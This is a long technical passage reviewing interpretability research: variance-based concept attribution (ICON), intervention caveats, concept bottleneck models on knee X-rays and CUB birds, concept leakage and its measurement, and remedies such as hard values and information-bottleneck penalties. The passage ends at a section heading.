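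Suppose snow alone explains 40 percent of a layer's variance and skis alone 36 percent, but skis add only 1 percent once snow is in the regression. If snow has the larger weight, ICON assigns 40 percent to snow and 1 percent to skis, while separate probes would make both look important.

The researchers tested this on skin-cancer classifiers by pasting the round frame of a microscope lens onto some images. One network had never seen the frame during training, so it could not have learned to rely on it. They then analysed this network using images in which the frame was increasingly common in melanoma cases. ICON's share for the frame stayed below 1 percent in the last two layers, while the linear probe's share reached up to 12 percent. When the researchers instead trained networks on images where the frame indicated melanoma, ICON's share for it rose to 43 percent in the most affected network.

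In a simulation with known answers, ICON's error in the layer before the output was 0.22, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1 (complete disagreement). The best of seven alternatives had an error of 0.39. In the output, a standard regression measure did slightly better than ICON (0.14 against 0.15).

The researchers also tested ICON on a network that identified binge drinkers from brain scans with 60.0 percent accuracy. ICON attributed the network's output mainly to the participants' sex, while a probe pointed to both sex and several health measures. To check ICON's result, the researchers retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated. Accuracy fell to 53.3 percent, close to chance, so sex accounted for most of what the network had learned, as ICON had indicated.

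ICON still relies on observing the network without changing it, and the share of a layer's variance that a concept explains does not measure how much the network uses that concept. If all four kinds of photograph in the mountain example are equally common, snow explains 20 percent of the variance in the first layer but none in the mountain score. The group therefore recommends following a concept through to the output. In the network trained on images without the microscope frame, the frame could be detected in the early layers but not in later ones.

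Giving shared variance to the concept with the largest weight is also a convention. It reduces false alarms but could credit the wrong one of two closely related concepts. If the list contained skis but not snow, ICON would still credit skis with variance that belongs to snow. A large share of unexplained variance can be a sign that a concept is missing, but it doesn't identify the concept, and it also appears when the network represents a listed concept nonlinearly.

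### What an intervention shows

Lee and colleagues count a representation as used only if changing it alters the output as a change in the concept should. The church pictures without trees meet this standard. A fall in accuracy shows only that the network depended on something the intervention removed or disturbed, in that layer and for those inputs.

An intervention can also create activations that no real input produces. In the mountain example, setting unit 2 to zero turns (3, 3) into (3, 0), which matches none of the four photographs. Suppose the second layer also has a unit that computes max(0, unit 1 − unit 2 − 2.5). It outputs 0 for every photograph, because unit 1 never exceeds unit 2 by more than 2. After the intervention it outputs 0.5, which could change the score even though the unit has no effect on the score of any of the four photographs. Removing the snow direction is safer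 here because it turns (4, 2) into (3, 3), which the same steep slope would produce without snow.

The choice of replacement value therefore matters. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their average activation did more damage than setting them to zero. One possible reason is that many units are off for most pictures, so zero is a more typical value for them than the average. Morcos and colleagues warn that fixing units at a very unlikely value would probably damage performance drastically.

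Removing the same number of random directions of the same size, as Elazar and colleagues did, helps separate the effect of a concept from general disruption. In the steering experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, random directions of equal length worked only 0.14 percent of the time, so disruption alone can't explain the 56 percent success rate. Tiwari and colleagues also checked that the model still answered "True" or "False" every time, and that removing the shared features took away only 5.7 percent of the activations' length on average. These checks make a general breakdown unlikely, but they would not detect a normally inactive unit that had become active.

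In activation patching, each copied vector is realistic because it comes from a real picture. The combination can still be unusual, since a token from a picture with several objects ends up among tokens from a picture with only one. This may partly explain why Huang and Chang could raise a count from 1 to 3 in one test but never to the full 4.

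## Concept bottleneck models: predicting knee grades and bird species through named concepts

Researchers have to intervene in an ordinary network to find out whether it uses a concept, and the intervention may also disturb other things. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) avoids this problem by computing its answer as f(g(x)), where g predicts concept values from the input x and f receives only those values. Two knee X-rays with the same predicted concept values therefore get the same arthritis grade, even if they differ in other ways.

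To build a CBM from an ordinary network, Koh and colleagues resize one layer so that it has one unit per concept, then train each unit to match its concept's label. The network must compute the grade from these units, because if the concepts were only a side output, changing the value for "bone spurs" would have no effect on the grade.

Although the second part of the model makes its predictions from the named concepts, the design does not guarantee that it uses every concept, because it may give some no weight. The second part also relies on the number in the unit labelled "bone spurs", and whether that number represents bone spurs and nothing else depends on how the model was trained.

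### Three training schemes

Each training example has an input *x*, concept labels *c* and a correct answer *y*. The loss L_C measures how far the predicted concepts are from their labels, summed over all concepts, and L_Y measures how far the predicted answer is from *y*. Koh and colleagues compare three ways of combining the two losses.

| Scheme | What g minimizes | What f minimizes |
|---|---|---|
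| Independent | Σ L_C(g(x), c) | Σ L_Y(f(c), y) |
| Sequential | Σ L_C(g(x), c) | Σ L_Y(f(g(x)), y), with g already fixed |
| Joint | Σ [L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c)] | the same sum, at the same time |

In independent training, f learns from the true concept labels, but in use it receives g's imperfect predictions. Sequential training removes this mismatch, so f can learn to give less weight to concepts that g predicts badly. Joint training also lets g change its concept values if that improves the final answer.

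The weight λ determines how much the concept loss counts relative to the task loss. Suppose an adjustment to g would lower the task loss by 0.05 but raise the concept loss by 1. With λ = 0.01, the total loss would fall by 0.04, so training would push g towards the adjustment. With λ = 1, the total would rise by 0.95, so training would push g away from it. As λ approaches zero, the joint model becomes an ordinary network trained without the concept labels, and as λ grows very large, it approaches the sequential model.

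### Knee X-rays and bird photographs

The knee data come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, which follows people with or at risk of osteoarthritis. There are 36,369 data points from 4,172 patients, each covering one knee at one visit. The model predicts a severity grade from 0 to 3. Koh and colleagues started with 18 clinical concepts and dropped 8 that were absent from at least 95 percent of the training X-rays. The remaining 10 describe bone spurs, narrowing of the joint space and hardening of the bone in different parts of the knee. Radiologists use these signs to assign the grade, so the task suits a concept bottleneck unusually well.

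For the birds, Koh and colleagues used the CUB dataset, where the model has to choose among 200 species. Each photograph's labels for 312 attributes came from a single crowdworker who was not a bird expert. The labels were noisy, since one person might call a belly red and another rufous. To reduce the noise, they took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs had the label "black wings", all of them got it. They then kept the 112 attributes that at least ten species had after the vote.

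The vote removes noise, but it also makes the labels describe the species instead of the individual photograph. A crow gets the label "black wings" even if its wings are hidden. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the example of the black tern, which has black underparts in most photographs but white ones in some. After the vote, a model that correctly predicts white underparts counts as wrong, and it may then misidentify the species. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that a model could also get every attribute right by recognizing the species and predicting the attributes listed for it. High concept accuracy on CUB is therefore weak evidence that a model uses the wings in the image to predict their colour.

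### Accuracy with and without the bottleneck

The knee errors in the table are root mean square errors, measured in steps on the 0 to 3 scale for the grade and in standard deviations for the concepts. A model that always predicted the average would therefore have a concept error of about 1. The bird errors are the percentage of wrong answers. The standard network has no concept outputs, so its concept errors come from linear probes.

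| Model | Knee grade error | Bird species error | Knee concept error | Bird concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 0.680 | 9.3% |

On the knees, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential and joint models did slightly better than the standard network. Much of this gain probably comes from the additional labels, since a network that predicted the concepts only as a side output, without a bottleneck, reached 0.425. On the birds, the joint model's error rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than the standard network's, and the independent model's was 6.5 points higher. With 112 attributes, a concept error of 3.4 percent means nearly four wrong attributes per photograph.

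Later results on CUB depend on which models are compared. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) report 71.0 percent accuracy for a joint CBM and 71.2 percent for an ordinary network. In *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026), a linear classifier that uses no concepts reaches 84.4 percent, while four recent bottleneck methods range from 73.4 to 82.0 percent.

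Concept labels can also reduce the number of training examples a model needs. With about a quarter of the knee data, the sequential model did as well as the standard network did with all of it. Koh and colleagues explain how this can happen with a simplified case in which every relationship is linear and the answer depends on the input only through the concepts. They compare the two models' *excess error*, meaning the error beyond that of the best possible prediction. With a large amount of data, the ratio of the independent model's excess error to the standard model's is at most

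((k/d) σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

Here *k* is the number of concepts, *d* is the number of input values, and σ_C² and σ_Y² are the amounts of noise in the concepts and in the answer. With 10 concepts, 1,000 input values, σ_Y² = 1 and σ_C² = 0.1, the limit is 0.11 / 1.1, or 0.1, so the bottleneck removes at least 90 percent of the excess error. If the concepts are noisier than the answer (σ_C² = 1 and σ_Y² = 0.1), the limit is 0.91, and the guaranteed reduction is only about 9 percent. The result doesn't apply to concept lists that omit information the task needs, because the simplified case excludes them.

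### Probes on a network trained without the list

Koh and colleagues also tested whether the concept labels were necessary during training, or whether an analyst could recover the same concepts from a standard network afterwards. For the knees, they trained linear probes on several layers and kept the best. The average correlation between predicted and true concepts was 0.72 for the probes and 0.84 for the bottleneck models. For the birds, the probes had an error rate of about 9 percent, compared with about 3 percent for the bottleneck models. The F1 score, which penalizes both missed attributes and false alarms, was 0.77 for the probes and 0.92 for the bottleneck models.

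This is evidence that networks trained without the list don't represent its concepts as cleanly. They may still contain the information, since a linear probe can miss it. For the birds, the researchers probed only one late layer, and an earlier one might have given better results.

The size of the gap depends on the data. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* using AUROC. This is the probability that a model ranks a random example with the concept above a random one without it. On artificial data, a probe on an ordinary network scored 0.716 and a CBM 0.837. On photographs of animals the scores were 0.991 and 0.993, and on chest X-rays 0.743 and 0.744. On a second measure, which gives more weight to finding rare concepts, the CBM still scored higher on the chest X-rays, by 0.224 to 0.170. Training with the list therefore sometimes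 makes concepts much easier to read from a network, but an ordinary network can represent some lists almost as well.

### Correcting a concept

A *concept intervention* replaces a predicted concept value with a corrected one and recalculates the answer. Suppose f computes a knee's grade as 0.5 + 0.6 × narrowing + 0.4 × spurs. If g predicts 2 for narrowing and 0 for spurs, the predicted grade is 1.7. A radiologist who sees spurs of severity 2 can change the 0 to 2, which raises the predicted grade to 2.5. If the true grade is 3, the error falls from 1.3 to 0.5.

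Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections with the labels in the dataset:

1. Correct each concept separately on a validation set, and rank the concepts by how much this improves the grades.
2. On the test X-rays, replace the predicted value of the top concept with its true value and recalculate the grades.
3. Correct the second concept as well, and continue down the ranking.

Correcting two of the ten concepts lowered the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent model did best, although it had been slightly worse than the others without corrections. Its second part had been trained on true concept values, which are what a correction provides.

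In a joint model with λ = 0.01, intervening with correct concept values made the grades slightly less accurate. With so little weight on the concept labels, the model had learned values that did not match the concepts well. Suppose its "spurs" unit outputs 3 for almost every severe case, whether or not there are spurs, and f has learned to associate 3 with severe arthritis. Correcting the value to 1 in a severe case with few spurs would then wrongly lower the grade. A concept's predicted value can contain information that its true label does not, which is called *concept leakage*.

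### Interventions on the birds

On CUB, f receives raw scores in the sequential and joint models, so the researchers could not enter 0 or 1. Instead, they replaced a score with the 5th or 95th percentile value from the training data. They corrected related attributes, such as all the possible wing colours, as a group, and chose the groups in random order.

Interventions substantially improved the independent and sequential models, but not the joint model, which had been the most accurate of the three. A joint model whose second part received probabilities instead of raw scores responded better to corrections, but its error without corrections was 22.4 percent instead of 19.9 percent. A developer may therefore have to choose between a model that is more accurate on its own and one that people can correct.

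The order of corrections also matters. Shin and colleagues needed 43 corrections per photograph to halve the error on CUB when they chose attributes at random, but only 12 when they started with the attributes whose predicted probabilities were closest to 0.5. Correcting every attribute reduced the error to zero, but each species has its own list of attributes after the majority vote, so supplying the full list in effect supplies the species. On a collection of skin images, the error was still about 29 percent after all concepts had been corrected.

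Hidden body parts cause another problem. If a bird's wing was not visible, Koh and colleagues set all of its wing attributes to "absent" during an intervention. But a black tern's wings are still black when they are out of view, and the model has learned to predict them. Shin and colleagues tested this practice on photographs for which the model had already predicted every attribute correctly. The interventions should have changed nothing, but they increased the error more than sevenfold.

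### Corrections by people

All these corrections came from dataset labels, not from people using the model. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested human corrections with 12 dermatology experts, who each diagnosed ten skin images with a CBM's help. The seven experts who changed concept values were right 78.6 percent of the time, compared with 78.0 percent for the five who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a second study, 104 people played blackjack with advice from a CBM, and again those who changed concept values were not significantly more accurate.

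The experts' changes generally did not make the concept values less accurate, but the model's own diagnoses mostly did not improve. The expert study was too small to rule out a useful effect, and participants chose whether to intervene. Still, the large gains in the simulations may not carry over to ordinary use, where people correct only two or three concepts and don't know which ones most affect the model's predictions.

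Interventions are also possible in networks other than CBMs. Laguna and colleagues train a probe to predict concepts from an ordinary network's activations, then look for similar activations for which the probe outputs the corrected concepts. The rest of the network calculates a new answer from these activations. This improved predictions for animals and birds but not for chest X-rays. The chest X-ray networks may not have relied on the listed concepts, or the probe may have found directions that the networks did not use. After the researchers fine-tuned the networks to respond to corrections, interventions on the chest X-rays worked better than in a CBM.

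### New backgrounds for the birds

A bottleneck might also protect a model from misleading patterns in its training data. To test this, Koh and colleagues made TravelingBirds, a version of CUB in which they cut out each bird and pasted it onto a photograph of a place. In the training images, each species had its own kind of place, so black-billed cuckoos always appeared on forest paths. The researchers then shuffled the places for the test images, putting the cuckoos in coffee shops.

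The standard network misidentified 62.7 percent of the test birds, while the joint and independent models misidentified 48.2 percent and the sequential model 49.6 percent. The bottleneck models probably did better because many species share an attribute such as black wings, so the training images show it against many backgrounds. The background therefore predicts the attribute poorly, even though it predicts the species perfectly.

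The protection is only partial, since the bottleneck models still got almost half of the birds wrong. Their concept error was about 7 percent, or roughly eight wrong attributes per photograph, twice as many as on the original images. The protection also depends on the list of concepts, because an attribute that only one species had would always appear against the same kind of background, and g could learn to predict it from the background alone.

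## Concept leakage: how it was found, measured and reduced

A concept's label is often yes or no, but the network's prediction for it can be any number between 0 and 1. Suppose g outputs 0.91 for "black wings" on every photograph of a crow and 0.97 on every photograph of a raven. Both values count as correct because both species have black wings, but f can learn that 0.91 goes with crows and 0.97 with ravens. If someone then confirms the concept by setting the value to 1, the difference disappears, and f can no longer use it to tell the species apart.

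Joint training encourages this kind of code because it can reduce the task loss far more than it raises the weighted concept loss. With the usual loss for yes-or-no labels, lowering the crows' value from 0.97 to 0.91 raises the concept loss from 0.03 to 0.09. With λ = 0.01, the weight Koh and colleagues used for the birds, this increase adds about 0.0006 to the total loss. Telling two equally likely species apart can reduce the task loss by up to 0.69.

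### Knee models with a single concept

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested for leakage by training knee models with only one clinical concept in the bottleneck, repeating this for each of the ten concepts. For comparison, they predicted the arthritis grade from the concept's true value alone. The table shows the errors on the grade's scale of 0 to 3.

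| Model | Error with one concept | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.16 |

For all ten concepts, the joint model's single value predicted the grade much better than the concept's true value did, which should not have happened if it had represented only that concept. In the most extreme case, the error was 0.44 with the joint model and 0.80 with the true value. A joint model with one concept also did almost as well as one with all ten, so its single unit must have worked largely as a general severity score, whichever concept it was named after. This happened with λ = 1, which weights the concept labels much more strongly than the λ used for the birds.

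Margeloiu and colleagues considered the sequential and independent models similar to the true values, and suggested that independent training may be the only scheme that works as intended. But in their results, the sequential model had a lower error than the true value for nine of the ten concepts, by as much as 0.09. Even the independent model, which used the same second part as the true-value comparison, had a lower error for three concepts, by 0.04 or 0.05. Some of the extra information in the predicted values may be about the concept itself. For example, a predicted value of 1.6 for narrowing could be more precise than a radiologist's choice between 1 and 2.

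### Predicting odd and even from irrelevant concepts

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) reports leakage even though g was trained without knowledge of the task. The task was to decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, and the two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". The researchers removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test images, so the true value of both concepts was always "no". With equal numbers of odd and even digits, a model that received only these true values could not exceed 50 percent accuracy.

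They first trained g to predict the two concepts, then trained f to predict odd or even from g's probabilities, which gave 69 percent accuracy.

This happens because g's probability for "is a 4" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between fours and other digits. One image might get 0.001 and another 0.01, and although both values mean "no", the difference reflects what the digits look like. The probabilities for "is a 4" correlated at −0.72 with an image's position along the direction in which the images varied most. A model using only that position could tell odd from even with 86 percent accuracy.

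Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, show the same effect with four clusters of points on a plane. The concept is present in the upper two clusters and absent in the lower two. Suppose g simply converts a point's height into a probability:

| Height of the cluster's centre | Concept | Predicted probability | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
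| 2 | present | 0.88 | B |
| 1 | present | 0.73 | A |
| −1 | absent | 0.27 | B |
| −2 | absent | 0.12 | A |

The true concept does not help predict the answer, since each answer is equally common with and without it, but the four probabilities identify the clusters and therefore the answers. In the experiment, where the clusters were spread out, a classifier was 85.6 percent accurate when it used the probabilities and 49.5 percent accurate when they were rounded to 0 or 1. Lockhart and colleagues also repeated the odd-or-even test with threes and fours as the missing digits, and accuracy was 67.3 percent with probabilities and 50.5 percent with rounded values.

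The amount of leakage also depends on design choices that seem minor, such as whether f receives raw scores or probabilities. In an artificial task by Mahinpei and colleagues, the true concepts allowed 74.5 percent accuracy, but a sequential model reached 95.9 percent with raw scores and 89.5 percent with probabilities. A bottleneck model's high accuracy is therefore not evidence that its concepts explain the task.

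### Two kinds of leakage, measured in bits

*Mutual information*, written I(A; B), measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. If a bird is equally likely to be a crow or a raven, the uncertainty is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. Learning that the wings are black doesn't reduce it, so the true label provides 0 bits of information about the species. The predicted value provides 1 bit, because learning whether it is 0.91 or 0.97 removes all the uncertainty.

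*Task leakage* occurs when a concept's predicted value contains more information about the answer than its true value does:

I(predicted Cᵢ; Y) > I(true Cᵢ; Y)

*Inter-concept leakage* occurs when two predicted values contain more information about each other than the true values do:

I(predicted Cᵢ; predicted Cⱼ) > I(true Cᵢ; true Cⱼ)

Mahinpei and colleagues found inter-concept leakage in a joint model with three unrelated concepts. Each concept's predicted value should have predicted the other two concepts no better than chance, an AUROC of 0.5, but the actual AUROCs were between 0.63 and 0.67. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) describes leakage as a shortcut that models learn when the concepts are not sufficient for predicting the answer. Insufficient concepts can't be the only cause, because these three concepts determined the answer completely.

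Mutual information captures any statistical relationship, including some that correlation misses. For example, a value that is high for very mild and very severe cases but low in between can have zero correlation with severity, even though it is informative about severity. Mahinpei and colleagues tested *concept whitening*, a method that removes the correlations between concept values, and found that they could still predict concepts from the values assigned to other concepts.

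### Estimating leakage

In 2025, Parisini and colleagues proposed two scores, one for each kind of leakage. The task score is the extra information that the predicted concept values contain about the answer, averaged over the concepts. The inter-concept score is the extra information that they contain about other concepts, averaged over pairs of concepts. Both scores are zero if the predicted values contain no more information than the true ones. Both use mutual information, which researchers have to estimate from a limited number of examples.

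*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) calculated these scores for four models that sort drawings of robots into two types by their body parts. The standard CBM represents each concept as a single value, CEM as a learned vector and ProbCBM as a probability distribution. ECBM predicts the answer directly from the image until someone corrects a concept, then predicts it from the concepts.

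The researchers also rounded some of each model's concept predictions to "present" or "absent". Rounding doesn't correct any wrong predictions, so a model that relies only on whether each concept is present should stay equally accurate.

| Model | Task leakage | Inter-concept leakage | Change in accuracy with its own rounded answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 0.052 | 0.012 | 0.0 points |
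| CEM | 0.098 | 0.024 | −18.0 points |
| ProbCBM | 0.108 | 0.041 | −17.7 points |
| ECBM | 0.002 | 0.000 | −6.0 points |

The leakage scores come from a single training run, so small differences between them mean little. ECBM's scores are close to zero only because it does not compute its answer from the concept values. These low scores show that the concept values contain little extra information, but they don't help explain why the model gave its answer. The test with rounded answers reveals a problem, because ECBM loses accuracy as soon as it has to use the concepts.

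ECBM ranks at the opposite end on a different measure of leakage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) tests whether a model's internal values carry information about image properties that are not on the concept list, such as the colour of the floor. One classifier predicts the property from the true concepts, and another predicts it from the true concepts plus the internal values. The measure is how much adding the internal values reduces uncertainty about the property, as a share of the property's total uncertainty. On Shapes3D, a collection of computer-drawn scenes, the reduction was 47.1 percent for ECBM, 45.5 percent for an ordinary network and 18.1 percent for a standard CBM.

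*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler definition: the model's accuracy minus the best accuracy that the true concepts allow, or zero if the difference is negative. For the odd-or-even experiment, this gives 69 − 50 = 19 percentage points. But the measure can miss leakage when the true concepts predict the label well. The true values of all ten knee concepts allow an error of 0.16, and the joint model's error was 0.42, so an error-based version of the measure would show no leakage. Yet the models with one concept suggest that joint training does cause leakage on this task.

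*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* avoids this problem by shuffling the concept labels among the images and retraining the model. The shuffled labels contain no information about the image or the answer, so accuracy above chance is a sign of leakage. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage.

### Hard values

The most direct remedy is to round the predicted values, which turns both 0.91 and 0.97 into 1. But rounding also removes information about g's certainty from the input to f. Lockhart and colleagues demonstrate this with a dataset in which one of the two answers is correct exactly when the concept cannot be determined. Accuracy was 99.7 percent with probabilities and 51.9 percent with rounded values.

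To keep some of the uncertainty, the method runs the concept predictor g many times with randomly chosen units switched off, rounds each result and averages them. If the concept is clearly present, nearly every run gives 1, however far the image lies from the boundary. If the concept is ambiguous, the results vary and the average is closer to 0.5. This raised accuracy on the ambiguous dataset to 95.2 percent, while accuracy on the odd-or-even test stayed at chance. It worked less well on a dataset with only slight ambiguity, where accuracy was 59.5 percent, compared with 99.5 percent for ordinary probabilities. Strictly speaking, the uncertainty is also information that the true label does not contain, so the method allows one form of leakage to block others.

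Mahinpei and colleagues warn that hard values can also contain more information than intended. They divided images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 with random boundaries and treated the side on which an image fell as a concept. These concepts have no meaning to people, yet many of them together predicted odd or even well:

| Random concepts | Accuracy with hard values | Accuracy with soft values |
|---|---|---|
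| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

The hard-value results may not be leakage as defined above, because the true labels of the random concepts also contain information about the digits. But they show that a long list of yes-or-no values can predict an answer without explaining it. Eight such values have 256 possible combinations, enough to give each of CUB's 200 species its own code. Rounded predictions can also leak information through systematic mistakes. If g wrongly predicts "not black" for ravens and for no other black bird, f can use the mistake to recognize ravens.

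### Independent training

Margeloiu and colleagues favour independent training. Because f learns only from true concept labels, it never receives soft values such as 0.91 and 0.97 during training and can't learn to treat them as a code. However, f still receives soft values when the model is in use, unless the developer rounds them, and these can affect the answer in ways that the true labels would not. Independent training can also reduce accuracy, as it did on the bird dataset.

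### Predicting concepts one after another

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), give two reasons why models with soft values are more accurate than models that use only true concepts. The concept list may leave out something the task needs, and the concept predictor may be too simple.

An ordinary g predicts each concept separately. Suppose a blurred photograph shows a bird whose wings and breast are either both black or both white. g gives a probability of 0.5 for black wings and 0.5 for a black breast. If f treats these as independent, it assigns a probability of 0.25 to black wings with a white breast, a combination the bird cannot have.

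Their *autoregressive* model predicts the concepts in order, and each prediction takes the earlier ones into account:

p(c₁, …, c_k | x) = p(c₁ | x) · p(c₂ | x, c₁) · … · p(c_k | x, c₁, …, c_{k−1})

Once the model has chosen "black wings", it gives "black breast" a probability close to 1. The second part receives hard values, so it can't use small differences between probabilities, but the concepts are still consistent with each other. However, the predictor is more complicated and has to work through the concepts one by one. In the comparison by Almudévar and colleagues, the model was somewhat less accurate on CUB than a standard CBM (75.5 percent against 77.6 percent).

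### A loss that penalizes extra information

Almudévar and colleagues argue that the usual concept loss requires a value to carry information about its concept but doesn't stop it from carrying other information. They add a penalty that pulls each raw score towards a fixed target that depends only on the true label. For a yes-or-no concept, the target is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent.

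In the crow and raven example, the probabilities 0.91 and 0.97 correspond to raw scores of about 2.3 and 3.5. Both birds have black wings, so training pulls both scores towards 3. The model also adds random noise to the scores, which makes any small remaining difference hard for f to use. A weight γ sets the strength of the penalty. The method is a form of *information bottleneck*, a training objective that keeps the information needed for one purpose and removes the rest.

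They tested the method on Shapes3D, where the model had to identify an object's shape from a concept list that left out floor colour, wall colour and orientation. They also tested it on CUB with about half of the attribute groups missing.

| Model | Shapes3D: unlisted information | Shapes3D: accuracy | CUB: unlisted information | CUB: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 18.1% | 100.0% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
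| Autoregressive | 18.4% | 29.7% | 3.9% | 75.5% |
| Penalty, low γ | 2.5% | 100.0% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| Penalty, medium γ | 0.2% | 32.2% | 2.8% | 77.4% |
| Penalty, high γ | 0.0% | 30.1% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

The listed concepts in Shapes3D seem to allow only about 30 percent accuracy, so the standard CBM's perfect score must come mostly from leakage. The model with a low γ also scores perfectly, although by this measure its concept values contain only 2.5 percent of the unlisted information. The measure covers only the floor and wall colours here, and the concept values could contain information about the object's shape directly.

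The autoregressive model's measured leakage, which is as high as the standard CBM's, is also misleading, because Almudévar and colleagues measured the model's internal values before rounding and f receives only the rounded ones. The model's accuracy of 29.7 percent suggests that rounding blocks the leakage.

On CUB, the penalty had a smaller effect, and the differences in unlisted information were not much larger than the variation between training runs. A high γ reduced answer accuracy by about four percentage points, but concept accuracy only from 96.3 to 95.8 percent. Correcting many concepts made the answers worse in some standard CBMs, but generally improved them in models with the penalty. A developer still has to choose γ without measuring the unlisted information directly, since there are no labels for it.

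*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a related penalty and reports less leakage together with higher accuracy for both concepts and answers. The two results are compatible if the penalty mainly removes information that the task doesn't need. When the concept list leaves out information the task does need, as in Shapes3D, removing leakage must lower accuracy unless the developer adds the missing concepts or lets the information reach f by another route.

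Kalampalikis and colleagues instead restrict which concepts can affect which answers. In their clothing example, "tops" can influence the scores for T-shirts, pullovers and shirts, but not for other classes. This prevents f from using obviously irrelevant concepts, though someone has to specify the permitted connections. Leakage can still occur within those connections, because a soft value of 0.91 for "tops" could come to indicate a T-shirt and 0.97 a pullover.

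## When the concept list is too short for the task

On Shapes3D, the listed concepts seemed to allow only about 30 percent accuracy, so the standard CBM could identify every shape only through leakage. Lists that leave out something the task needs are common, because labels are expensive and nobody knows in advance which concepts will matter. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, uses mutual information to define the problem. A concept list is *incomplete* if

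I(Y; X | C) > 0

where X is the input, C the true concept values and Y the answer. In words, the input still provides information about the answer once the concepts are known. With a list of colours only, knowing that a bird is black leaves the 1 bit of uncertainty between crow and raven. If the photographs show size and tail shape clearly enough to tell the two apart, the list is missing 1 bit. If all the photographs are too blurred for that, the list is missing nothing, even though the species remains uncertain.

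A concept bottleneck model (CBM) can lose a lot of accuracy when its list is missing concepts. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues kept a random quarter of CUB's 112 attributes, a joint CBM's accuracy fell from 71.0 to 56.5 percent. An ordinary network, which doesn't use the list, stayed at about 71 percent.

### How much CUB's labels can explain

Whether the full list of 112 attributes is complete depends on how the attributes are labeled. The majority vote gives each species a unique set of attributes, so these labels identify the species perfectly, and Espinosa Zarlenga calls the list complete. Saralajew and colleagues call it incomplete because they consider what is visible in each photograph. Their audit of CUB, published in October 2026, measures how far the two sets of labels differ.

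The voted labels agree with the original per-image labels for about 82 percent of photograph-attribute pairs. Counting only the labels that crowdworkers marked as definite raises this to only 84 percent. In nearly two-thirds of the disagreements, the worker saw an attribute that the vote had removed, for example because only a minority of the species' photographs show it. In the rest, the vote assigned an attribute that the worker did not see.

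If the workers' labels were all correct, a model that predicted only what each photograph shows would match the voted labels about 82 percent of the time. CBMs trained on the voted labels match them about 95 percent of the time, but the per-image labels only 81 percent. They seem to have learned which attributes are typical of a species, including ones that a particular photograph doesn't show.

Saralajew and colleagues then trained classifiers to predict the species from the true per-image labels alone. The best was right 37.5 percent of the time, whereas widely used concept models exceed 70 percent. A model that relies only on the listed attributes could still do better than 37.5 percent, because the per-image labels are noisy and a yes-or-no label for "red belly" leaves out the shade of red, which a model could legitimately use. The gap shows that the labels can't account for the published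 accuracy, but it doesn't show where the rest comes from.

### Small patches and whole birds

The researchers limited how much of the photograph could affect a concept score by using BagNet, a network whose features each depend on one small patch. They took the best match among all patches as the concept's score. They trained the network only on the voted concept labels, then fitted a linear probe to predict the species from the scores.

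| Area behind each feature | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the concept scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the photograph (ResNet-50) | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Much of the species information in the ResNet-50's scores therefore seems to come from beyond a small patch. Small patches also make shapes and patterns harder to recognize, which explains part of the drop, and swapping the network may have changed more than the patch size. Saralajew and colleagues note that 42.8 percent is close to the accuracy that the true labels allow. This is weak evidence that the scores now contain only the listed concepts, because accuracy falls steadily as the patches shrink, so some patch size was bound to come close to that figure.

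Joint training restored species information. With 33-pixel patches, adding the task loss raised species accuracy from 42.8 to 55.0 percent but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4 to 70.6 percent.

The size of a network's activations can also carry species information. A standard concept score is the length of the photograph's activation vector, times the length of the concept's weight vector, times the cosine of the angle between them. In one concept bottleneck model, the two lengths accounted for 99.7 percent of the variation in scores. Fixing both at 1 reduced concept accuracy only from 82.8 to 81.6 percent, but reduced species accuracy from 39.8 to 3.4 percent.

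### Which part of the bird a score depends on

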